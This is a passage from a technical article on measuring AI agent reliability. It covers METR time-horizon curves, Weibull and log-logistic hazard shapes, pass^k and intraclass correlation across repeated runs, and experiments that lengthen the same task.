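Adding more tasks would measure the slope more precisely but wouldn't shorten the list of possible hazards.

Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed greatly in difficulty. The true within-task shape was 1, but a Weibull curve fitted to the pooled results had a shape of 0.532. If that shape described the agent, its hazard would fall by 28% with every doubling of progress, but the hazard within each task was constant. The fitted shape is even lower than Hamilton's range for leading models. Because Zhao chose how much the simulated tasks differed, the simulation shows that unequal tasks could account for Hamilton's shapes, but not that they do.

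### Why a slope above 1 is informative

Averaging over tasks can make a curve flatter than the curves for individual tasks, but not steeper. For example, if a task has a constant hazard, making it 100 times shorter reduces its chance of failure by a factor of at most 100. The same limit applies to the average failure rate over any mixture of such tasks. But on a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1.5, the failure rate on very short tasks is roughly proportional to task length to the power of 1.5, so making them 100 times shorter reduces it by a factor of about 1,000.

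No mixture of constant hazards can produce a slope above 1. Falling hazards are even less able to, because they concentrate failures near the start. In Zhao's model, such a slope therefore requires a hazard that rises within tasks.

A published pair of horizons is enough to tell which side of 1 the slope is on. At 80% success the odds are 4, so (h/t)^β = 4, which gives

80% horizon / 50% horizon = 4^(−1/β)

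The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is exactly a quarter when β = 1 and smaller when β is lower. If the ratio is at most a quarter, constant hazards can explain the curve.

In METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The ratio is 0.10, well below a quarter, so we can't tell from the curve whether the model's hazard falls, rises or stays constant during a task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists this pair and others from METR's data file, and the slopes in the table follow from the formula.

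| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 | 0.96 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is close enough to the boundary that its margins of error matter. The 95% interval for its 80% horizon alone runs from 52 to 159 minutes. In the data Ord used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is so close that rounding its horizons to the nearest minute could put it on either side.

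Published slopes come in different units. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length on the original suite. Dividing by ln(2) converts this to 0.87 in the units used here. That implies a ratio of 0.20, or a fivefold gap, which is in the middle of the four- to sixfold range that Kwa and colleagues reported.

### When the fitted slope misleads

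The quarter check assumes that the true curve is log-logistic. Without that assumption, only a ratio above 0.32 rules out constant hazards, because a single exponential has a ratio of 0.32 and mixing exponentials can only lower it. One of the gamma mixtures described earlier has a ratio of 0.28 although every hazard in it is constant, so the quarter check would wrongly indicate that its hazards rise.

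Hamilton found only Weibull shapes below 1, but Zhao's log-logistic fits to METR's original suite had slopes above 1 for 15 of 32 models. This apparent conflict probably arises because a ratio of the 80% to the 50% time horizon between 0.25 and 0.32 gives a log-logistic slope above 1 but a Weibull shape below 1. GPT-5's slope of 1.11, for example, implies a ratio of 0.29, and a Weibull curve with that ratio has a shape of 0.91. The log-logistic fit rules out a constant hazard within each task, while the Weibull fit allows it, and the data don't clearly favour either curve.

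GPT-5's slope also fell to 0.79 on METR's expanded suite. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. METR also reran the agents on new software, though that seems to have had only a small effect on the horizons. A model's tendency to fail early or late in a task shouldn't change because METR revised the benchmark, so the slope must partly reflect the choice of tasks.

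A few failures on very easy tasks can also flatten the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a steep log-logistic curve predicts almost no failures on the shortest tasks. Agents occasionally fail them anyway, which makes the fitted slope shallower. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

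That change raises the ratio from 0.10 to about 0.25. Much of the model's shallow slope therefore comes from failures on tasks that take a few minutes. Those failures are poor evidence of how its hazard changes over several hours of work.

Errors in the recorded task lengths have a similar effect because they mix tasks of different true lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of the true length. A METR researcher added further noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without noise. This put Opus 4.6's horizons at 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. The correction is very uncertain, but it suggests that timing errors explain some of the flattening and that the ratio would still be below a quarter without them.

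Differences between models' slopes may be mostly noise. METR held out one family of similar tasks at a time and tested how well each type of curve predicted the results on that family. A log-logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, and log-logistic and Weibull curves fitted separately to each model did about as well as each other. Fithian likewise found that a shared slope improved predictions. If individual slopes are this hard to estimate, Ord's puzzle about Opus 4.5 needs no special explanation, and it makes little sense to sort models by whether their slopes are just above or just below 1.

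### What remains of the Weibull fits

Hamilton and Ord were right that a single exponential describes the pooled curve poorly. An agent does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant hazard matched to its 50% horizon would predict. A Weibull curve is therefore better than an exponential for estimating success on a task drawn at random from a similar suite. Ord's earlier rule that doubling the length squares the success rate doesn't hold for the average across tasks, though it could still hold for each task.

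The fitted pooled shape, κ, also limits how fast the hazard can fall within a task, because the within-task shape, k, can't be lower than κ. If κ is 0.6, the hazard within a task falls by at most 24% with each doubling of progress. It might equally be constant or rising, so the fit doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task.

The lower human shape is ambiguous in the same way. The human curve also averages over testers of different skill, as Ord noted in 2025, so humans could have a shape of 0.37 without being any better than AI agents at recovering from mistakes.

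Whether the hazard falls within tasks makes a practical difference when someone considers dividing up a long job. Suppose the pooled curve has a shape of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour, so that 20% of four-hour tasks succeed. Each of those tasks is now split into four one-hour parts, which must all succeed. If every part starts afresh, behaves like the first hour of the original task and has the same difficulty Z, the results are:

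| Hazard within a task | Whole task | Four separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 20% | 6% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 20% | 20% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 20% | 35% |

The same published curve is compatible with splitting the job being harmful, neutral or helpful. In the first row, all tasks are equally difficult, so each part succeeds half the time and the chance of four successes is 0.5^4. With a constant hazard, splitting changes nothing. In the last row, if a one-hour task has a log failure of Z, an undivided four-hour task has 16Z, but four separate one-hour tasks total only 4Z. An undivided two-hour task also has 4Z, and the pooled curve gives 35% for tasks of that length.

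*On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a forum post, applies Hamilton's declining hazard to the costs of running agents and checking their work. The pooled curve is enough to estimate how many long tasks will succeed on average, but deciding where to divide a particular job or when to restart it requires k.

The limits on k also depend on Zhao's assumption that tasks have the same spread of difficulty at every length. Fithian's nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes casts doubt on that assumption and could make the fitted shape lower than the true shape within any task. METR's repeated runs of each task contain information about k that the pooled curve lacks, and Zhao found no evidence in them that hazards fall.

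## Telling hard tasks from unreliable runs

The pooled curve shows an agent's average success rate over tasks of each length. If its 50% time horizon is one hour, its chance of success on a particular one-hour task may still be higher or lower than 50%. Predicting how it will do on that task requires its per-task reliability, which is the share of repeated runs of the task that succeed.

Suppose two benchmarks have an overall success rate of 50%. In the first, the AI succeeds half the time on every task. In the second, it always succeeds on half the tasks and never succeeds on the rest. One run per task can't distinguish the benchmarks, but two runs can, because both succeed on 25% of tasks in the first benchmark and 50% in the second. With six runs per task, all six have the same result on about 3% of tasks in the first benchmark (2 × 0.5^6) and on every task in the second.

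The table adds a benchmark between these extremes, in which success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| | Every task at 50% | Rates evenly spread | Half always, half never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs both succeed | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Next run succeeds, after one success | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| Six runs all agree | 3% | 29% | 100% |

In the first benchmark, failures happen by chance, so it is worth retrying a failed task, but one success doesn't guarantee another. In the second, every run of a task has the same outcome, so retrying is useless and the user needs only one trial run to learn whether the AI can do the task.

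### Where METR's data lie

METR's tasks are between the two extremes, and closer to the second. METR's page of current results gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Over that range, the success rate on the fitted curve drops only from about 60% to 40%. If success depended on length alone, six runs would all succeed or all fail on at most about 5% of these tasks, but GPT-5's runs did so on about two thirds.

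"Every time" here means in every one of a handful of runs. A task with a true success rate of 90% has a 53% chance of passing all of six runs, so some of the tasks in the top third probably fail now and then. For a single task, six successes in six runs are compatible with a success rate as low as 61%, at 95% confidence.

The same pattern holds across METR's expanded suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. They calculated that the figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length. That prediction is far above 3% because most tasks are much shorter or much longer than a given model's horizon, and runs on those tasks would nearly always have the same result anyway. The difference is clearer in the mixed results, which made up 17% of cases rather than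 the predicted 40%.

Some of the extra agreement comes from tasks that are unusually easy or hard for their length whichever model attempts them, but that doesn't seem to explain all of it. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives each task its own difficulty and still includes a correlation between one AI model's runs on the same task. Their reason is that a single ability score and a single difficulty score don't fully describe how a particular model does on a particular task. For example, a model may know one software library well and another badly.

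### Pass^k and the size of the spread

Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, is a standard way to report results from repeated runs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same kind of request correctly many times. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model and uses software tools to change orders or flight bookings. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer what they needed to know. The simulated customer gets the same instructions in every run of a task, but the wording of the conversation varies.

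Evaluators estimate pass^k by counting combinations of runs, as they do for pass@k. If a task has six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs are both successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%. Squaring the observed success rate of 75% would give 56%, which is slightly too high because it includes pairing a run with itself. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

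This average is at least the single-run success rate raised to the power k, again by Jensen's inequality, because p^k is a convex function of p. When k is 2, the excess equals the variance of the success rates across tasks. In the 50% benchmarks, pass^2 is 0.25 plus that variance, which is zero if all tasks have the same success rate and 0.25 if half always succeed and half always fail. The single-run rate is the upper limit for pass^k, which reaches it only if every task either always succeeds or always fails.

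*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides newer figures, from coding agents run ten times on each of the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. The table compares pass^k for two of these agents and one from τ-bench with the value expected if every task had the same success rate.

| Agent and benchmark | One run | k | Pass^k if all tasks were alike | Measured pass^k |
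|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 61% | 8 | 2% | 25% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 10% | 49.1% |

Yao and colleagues rightly took GPT-4o's drop from 61% to about 25% as a sign of inconsistency, since a perfectly consistent agent would have stayed at 61%. But the drop would have been much larger if GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task, so the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty for GPT-4o. The differences might have been larger if Yao and colleagues had not cleaned up the retail tasks beforehand. They ran each task more than 40 times with another model and checked every task with few or no successes, because ambiguous instructions can also make an agent fail every time.

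Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k runs, so subtracting pass^k from pass@k gives the share with mixed results. DeepSWE-preview had a pass@5 of 52.9%, and its five runs gave mixed results on 37% of tasks. For Devstral-2, the mixed share was 27%. *Key Findings*, a page from a Princeton project that tracks the reliability of agents, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for all the models it covers.

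Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most likely next token, doesn't remove variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent's score at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs of the whole benchmark. Rounding in parallel computation can change a token, and the rest of the run may then differ.

Some evaluators prefer a ratio. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-run success rate. This gives the chance that two more runs succeed after the first one does. The ratio is easy to interpret, but it depends on the average success rate as well as on the spread across tasks. If all tasks are equally hard, it is 25% at a success rate of 50% and 81% at a success rate of 90%.

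### Same average, different reliability

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of repeated runs in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, had nearly the same success rate on a single run.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
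| Success on one run | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks passed in no run | 147 | 31 |

Both models were tested on the same tasks, so the difference between their results can't come from the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's results resemble those from the benchmark where each task always or never succeeds, while Kimi-K3's are closer to those from the one where every task can succeed or fail on any run.

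Which model is more useful depends on whether someone can check the result. With a reliable check and up to 20 tries per task, Kimi-K3 would complete 94% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 71%. Without a check, GPT-6 Astra is the better choice if users can test it beforehand and give it only the tasks it passes consistently. *Bank-World (2026)* reports a smaller example, with 25 banking tasks and eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts, while a Claude Opus model solved 17 at least once and six on all eight.

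Li and colleagues report headline pass^20 figures that are somewhat too high. They calculate them by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but use it because the unbiased one is zero for any task with even one failed run. This method gives Kimi-K3 a pass^20 of 17.6%, although it succeeded in all 20 runs on only 13.4% of the tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, the two figures are close, at 46.9% and 45.6%.

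### Splitting the variance

The intraclass correlation is a single number for how far a benchmark's results depend on which task an agent attempts, as opposed to luck on the run. If the average success rate is m, the results of single runs have a total variance of m(1 − m). Part of this is the variance of success rates between tasks, and the rest is variation between runs of the same task. The intraclass correlation is the first part divided by the total:

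intraclass correlation = (pass^2 − m²) / (m(1 − m))

It is 0 if every task has the same success rate, 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and a third if the success rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

Researchers often estimate the intraclass correlation with a beta-binomial model, which fits a beta distribution to the tasks' success rates. Kazdan and colleagues use the same fit to forecast pass@k. The correlation is 1/(α + β + 1), where α and β are the distribution's parameters, and the same two parameters give pass^k for every k. For GPT-4o on τ-bench, the published single-run rate of 61% and pass^8 of 25% imply a correlation of about 0.42. The SWE-bench figures imply 0.56 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.71 for Devstral-2. The two SWE-bench fits use only the single-run rate and pass^5, so they can be checked against pass@5. They predict 56% for DeepSWE-preview and 77%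 for Devstral-2, and the measured values were 53% and 76%.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, argue that evaluators should publish this correlation alongside accuracy. They ran most models 64 times per question. On the hardest level of GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% with a correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.63. They conclude that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation also rises.

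That rule can fail badly. Suppose an old agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while a new one solves every task 99% of the time. The correlation falls from 1 to 0, yet the new agent is far better and more dependable for nearly any job. A low correlation means that differences between tasks are small compared with chance variation between runs. It doesn't by itself measure unreliability, so someone who needs to know how often a task will fail should look at the per-task rates.

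Repeated runs on the same coding problem seem to be especially highly correlated. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode problems. The five runs agreed on 79.7% of problems, and the median correlation was 0.74 (range 0.59 to 0.95). The temperature was a fairly low 0.3, and a higher one would probably have produced more mixed results.

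A correlation this high limits how much repeated runs can improve a benchmark's average score. If N problems are run R times each, the variance of the score is

(variance between problems + average variance within a problem / R) / N

More runs shrink only the second part. For the median model, even infinitely many runs per problem would narrow the margin of error by 14%. Treating the 495 runs as independent results would make the margin about half as wide as it should be for predicting scores on new problems. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend repeating runs mainly to measure the two parts, then using the rest of the budget for more problems.

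Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough to estimate the correlation to within about 0.1, while Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs for simpler tasks and at least 32 for complex ones. Part of the disagreement may come from the formulas. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate the variance between tasks with the raw variance of the task averages, which still includes some random variation between runs. If the true correlation is 0.5, their formula gives about 0.6 with two runs and 0.53 with eight. Zhou and colleagues subtract this random variation first, so their estimate is usable with far fewer runs.

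### Using a second run to find the within-task shape

With Zhao's method, we can also use the agreement between runs to learn how the hazard changes within a task, which the pooled curve can't show. In Zhao's model, a task of length t and difficulty Z has a log failure of Z(t/s)^k, where s is a fixed time scale and k, from here on, is the within-task shape rather than the number of runs. A k above 1 means that the hazard rises during the task.

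The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of the chance that one does, so its log failure is twice as large, 2Z(t/s)^k. A single run has the same log failure on a task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This is true for every value of Z, so it is also true of the average over tasks, as long as difficulty has the same distribution at every length:

pass^2 at length t = single-run success at length 2^(1/k) × t

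If we plot the curves against the base-2 logarithm of task length, the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k. With a constant hazard the shift is 1, so succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task.

The next table uses a single-run curve with a slope of 0.8 and a one-hour horizon, which all three shapes can produce.

| Within-task shape k | Two runs of a one-hour task are equivalent to one run of | Both runs succeed at the 50% horizon |
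|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling hazard) | 2.4 hours | 33% |
| 1 (constant) | 2 hours | 36% |
| 2 (rising) | 1.4 hours | 43% |

Strong agreement between runs of the same task therefore points to a rising hazard. If runs nearly always agree, tasks of the same length must differ greatly in difficulty. Averaging over those tasks makes the pooled curve much flatter, so each task's own curve must be much steeper than the pooled one. But the differences in the last column are small. Distinguishing a mildly falling hazard from a constant one requires telling 33% from 36%, which takes many tasks.

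Zhao also proved a version that doesn't require hazards to follow the Weibull form. If the average hazard up to each point never rises as a task goes on, the horizontal distance between the curves is at least 1 everywhere. So a distance below 1 anywhere rules out constant and falling hazards, but it doesn't prove that the hazard rises throughout the task.

### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the method to METR's original release of run data (TH1.0) and to the expanded release (TH1.1). For each model, Zhao fitted a log-logistic curve to the single-run success rates, then kept the slope fixed and shifted the curve to best match the pairs of runs. To get margins of error, Zhao repeatedly resampled whole families of tasks because, as METR explains, a family can contain up to 20 fairly similar tasks.

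Zhao found no sign that hazards fall during a task, since no model's 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above 1 in either release. This held in about a dozen variants of the analysis, but they reuse the same runs, so they aren't independent evidence. Some models could still have falling hazards, because many of the intervals include values on both sides of 1.

The estimates suggest a rising hazard for the leading models, which are those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. GPT-5's 1/k was 0.27 (interval 0.12 to 0.48) in TH1.0 and 0.46 (interval 0.27 to 0.76) in TH1.1. The table shows how many leading models had an interval entirely below 1.

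| Runs used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks timed with human testers | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | No estimate | 0 of 6 |

The third row is the main reason for doubt. In TH1.1, the result for leading models disappears when the analysis uses only tasks whose lengths METR measured with human testers. This could be partly because fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates also move towards 1. Across all the models in TH1.1, the median 1/k was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with human-timed tasks and 0.98 with tasks whose times were estimated. The combined figure is lower than either of the other two, which suggests that mixing the two kinds of task produces some of the apparent rise. The comparison is rough because the three medians cover different sets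 of models.

TH1.0 doesn't provide independent support, because the releases share 155 tasks and some of the same runs. Its strongest result, from pairs in different batches, also doesn't separate human-timed tasks from estimated ones.

Merlet Echavarría (2026) used four runs instead of two. According to Zhao, who cites the results, the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was on average 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon in TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter in TH1.1. In Zhao's model this ratio is 4^(1/k), so it would be 4 with a constant hazard and 1 if each task either always or never succeeded. The measured ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6. They come from the same runs as the two-run estimate, so they mainly confirm that the estimate doesn't depend on using pairs.

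If the average ratio applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its 50% time horizon would fall from 12 hours to five when it had to succeed in all four runs. Its pooled success rate at five hours is about 63%. If every five-hour task had that same success rate, the chance of four successes would be only about 16%. It would be 50% instead because the model would succeed almost every time on many five-hour tasks.

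### What can mislead the method

Zhao describes five ways the estimate can go wrong. The most worrying is correlation between runs that is unrelated to the task's difficulty. If METR launches several runs together and a server fault affects them all, their results will be similar, and the method will wrongly attribute this to a spread in difficulty and estimate a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches avoids the problem unless the batches share a fault.

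Zhao found no extra agreement within batches, but the test was weak. It detected an extra correlation of 0.1 in simulated data at most 13% of the time. However, raising a leading model's estimate to 1 would take a much larger correlation, at least 0.26 in TH1.1 and 0.57 in TH1.0.

The number of runs can also depend on how a task went. The method needs at least two runs of each task, so if evaluators rerun the harder long tasks more often, the spread of difficulty among the analyzed tasks will vary with length. Evaluators can't detect this from outcomes alone. In two of Zhao's examples with a constant hazard, it raised the estimated 1/k from 1 to 1.14 in one and 1.73 in the other.

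If the kind of task changes with length, the estimate can be too high or too low. When Zhao mixed two sources of tasks in proportions that varied with length, a true 1/k of 0.5 was estimated as 0.70 in one example and 0.32 in another. METR's suite is vulnerable to this problem because its short and long tasks come largely from different collections. Analysing each collection separately helps, but leaves fewer tasks in each analysis.

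Errors in human times usually make a rising hazard harder to detect. If the recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, the estimated 1/k is too high, by about 6% to 11% in Zhao's examples. An approximate correction lowered the median 1/k for leading models in TH1.1 from 0.52 to 0.43. But if the true times scatter around the recorded ones, as they might when an expert gives the same round estimate for several different tasks, the original estimate is unbiased and the correction makes it too low.

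The last problem arises when evaluators drop tasks that every model solves or that none does. These tasks don't help rank models, but they are part of the difficulty spread that the method measures. In one example, removing them gave an estimate of 1.69 for 1/k when the true value was 1, so the method requires the full set of tasks.

### Two readings of a shape above 1

Even if k really is above 1 for the leading models, the hazard may not rise as they work. Zhao's model treats a one-hour task as the first hour of a longer one with the same difficulty. On that assumption, a k of 2 means the hazard grows in proportion to the time already spent on the task. Errors that accumulate, such as an early bug that causes trouble later, could have this effect.

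The other reading is that difficulty grows faster than human time. With a k of 2, a task that takes people twice as long has four times the log failure. This could happen even if the hazard stays constant during each run, provided the work in two-hour tasks is harder from the first minute than the work in one-hour tasks. For example, a person may need only twice as long to design a program with four times as many ways for an agent to go wrong.

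Both readings predict the same results for METR's tasks, however many times METR runs them, because each task has only one length.

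## Testing the same task at several lengths

An evaluator can separate the two readings by giving an agent the same task at several lengths, changing only the number of steps. Ordinary benchmarks rarely allow this, because their long tasks differ from their short ones in content as well as length.

### The prefix assumption

The prefix assumption is that the first part of a long task goes just as it would if the task ended there. Anyone who treats a curve of success against task length as a record of progress through a task relies on it. Under this assumption, an agent that completes a 10-step task 90% of the time should also get through the first ten steps of the 80-step version 90% of the time.

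Suppose an agent completes a one-hour task 80% of the time and a different two-hour task 41% of the time. The negative log of the success rate is then four times as large for the second task. The hazard could be rising during each task, with a within-task shape k of 2, or it could be constant within each task but twice as high in the second.

Testing the agent on a one-hour version of the second task would show whether the hazard rises or stays constant. The agent should complete this version 80% of the time if the hazard rises and 64% of the time if it stays constant.

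The prefix assumption could still be false, because an agent may behave differently when it knows a job is long. In *R-Horizon*, models spent more of their tokens on the early problems in a chain and often stopped before the end. Evaluators should also compare the agent's performance on the short version with its performance on the opening of the long one. If it does worse on the opening of the long version, its hazard depends on the total length as well as on how far it has got.

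### When steps arrive one at a time

Sinha and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving models one step per turn. They supplied a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, so the test measures only whether it can keep carrying out instructions.

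All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, which they attribute to the length of the text. Adding errors lowered it further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Much larger models were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but did worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected by errors in the history,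 perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

These two effects have different consequences for a success curve. Sinha and colleagues count a run as successful only if it contains no mistakes. Self-conditioning starts only after a mistake, when the run has already failed, so it can't change the shape of that curve. It matters for tasks where an agent can make a mistake and still succeed, because one mistake makes the next more likely.

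In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) divided each step into parts and measured a separate hazard for each part. The model, Qwen3-8B, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

| Part of the step | Result over 20 runs of 400 steps |
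|---|---|
| Increasing the counter | No errors in 8,000 steps |
| Copying the code and adding | Hazard between 0.4% and 0.5% in every stretch of the run |
| Recognising duplicates | Hazard of 0.2% before step 200 and 1.1% after it |

A second machine gave similar results. A single success rate per step would have hidden that only one part clearly got worse, although the data don't rule out a rise of up to about twofold in copying and adding errors.

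Even the rise in duplicate errors doesn't show that the model got worse at the same work, because later steps looked the same as earlier ones but required the model to remember more. Some codes reappeared after 5 or 40 steps and others after 150 or 300, and the longest gaps could occur only late in the run. For the short gaps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The extra errors came from duplicates with long gaps and from new codes wrongly reported as duplicates. These false reports rose from 1 of 3,860 new records to 39 of 3,740, perhaps because there were more old codes to confuse with the new ones.

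Serval also tested whether the model would recover from an error. After about 100 steps, Serval changed one of the model's own counter values to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected itself. When Serval put the correct value before every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

### When the whole task arrives at once

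*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2025, without tools, on three kinds of repetitive work. The models received each problem in full. The simplest task was to replace each letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The others were adding long whole numbers and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics with a short multiplication table. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

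The exponential failed on all 19 combinations of model and task, because success stayed high on short strings and then collapsed. Hou and colleagues describe the collapse with the formula

success at length N = e^(−βNα^(N − 1))

where β is roughly the error rate per position on very short strings and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each added position. If α = 1, the curve is an ordinary exponential. The fitted values ranged from 1.003 to 1.10, but small values have large effects over a hundred positions. The table uses the fitted formula to compare the least and most sharply bent curves with an exponential that has the same 50% point.

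| Curve | Success at half the 50% length | Success at twice the 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 71% | 25% |
| Least bent of the 19 | 73% | 18% |
| Most bent of the 19 | 89% | Almost 0% |

Other formulas fitted about as well. Of these, a Weibull curve with a shape parameter above 1 did best on 14 of the 19 curves. Averaging over problems with different constant hazards can't produce a Weibull curve with a shape above 1.

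Hou and colleagues infer that errors at earlier positions affect later ones. But they fitted only the share of completely correct answers, which would look the same if a longer string made every letter harder, including the first. In that case the prefix assumption would be false, and the hazard might not rise during an answer. Recording where the first error occurs would help to distinguish these two explanations. The models also answered ten problems in each reply, so each string was only part of a much longer output.

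Another experiment shows directly that length matters. Hou and colleagues split Pauli strings into parts, prompted the model separately for each part, and had it combine the results. If the error rate per position were constant, splitting would not change the 50% length. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear gain when the answer had to include the overall sign or phase, because it often combined correct parts wrongly. Splitting should help under both explanations of the collapse, so this experiment can't show which is right.

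### Lengthening more realistic tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks for web, operating-system, database and robot agents. It either adds steps that even a perfect agent couldn't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it, or joins several separate tasks into one. Success fell abruptly in all four areas after a few extensions.

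The robot tasks involve two simulated arms and three coloured cubes. Mean success over three runs at four increasing lengths was as follows.

| Model | First length | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 variants | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

An exponential can fit any falling sequence of success rates if we choose the lengths freely, so the test is whether the lengths it needs are plausible. With a constant hazard, the logarithm of the success rate is proportional to task length. To fit the GPT-5 variants' results, the second, third and fourth versions of the task would have to be about 12, 18 and 34 times as long as the first. For Claude 4, the second would have to be 36 times as long. According to the project page for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, the robot tasks combine between one and five subtasks, so even with some extra steps for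 coordination, the second version can't plausibly be 12 times as long as the first. If the four versions consisted of one to four equal subtasks, a constant hazard would lower the GPT-5 variants' success rate only from 93% to 86%, 79% and 73%.

The departure from an exponential depends heavily on the first success rate, which is uncertain. The four GPT-5 rates match 25, 11, 7 and 2 successes out of 27. With 25 successes in 27 independent runs, the true rate could be as low as 76%, and an exponential would then require the second version to be only about three times as long as the first. Log failure roughly triples between the second and fourth lengths, which is much closer to what an exponential would predict.

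The added subtasks may also be harder than the original ones. The agent writes its whole plan before the arms move, so it can't react if one cube ends up in the way of another, and this becomes more likely with more subtasks. In the web and operating-system areas, Wang, Bai and colleagues began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in a baseline run, so the base tasks were easy for that agent. They didn't screen the steps they later inserted into the operating-system tasks in this way. Success could therefore drop sharply even for an agent with a constant hazard on equally hard steps.

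*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared different tasks within the same family. An AI assistant sees through a simulated person's camera and tells them what to do in tasks such as clearing up a laboratory. The 120 tasks fall into six categories, and task length is the number of actions the person needs with a perfect assistant. Success dropped quickly as tasks got longer, especially when the assistant had to guide someone step by step or plan under constraints.

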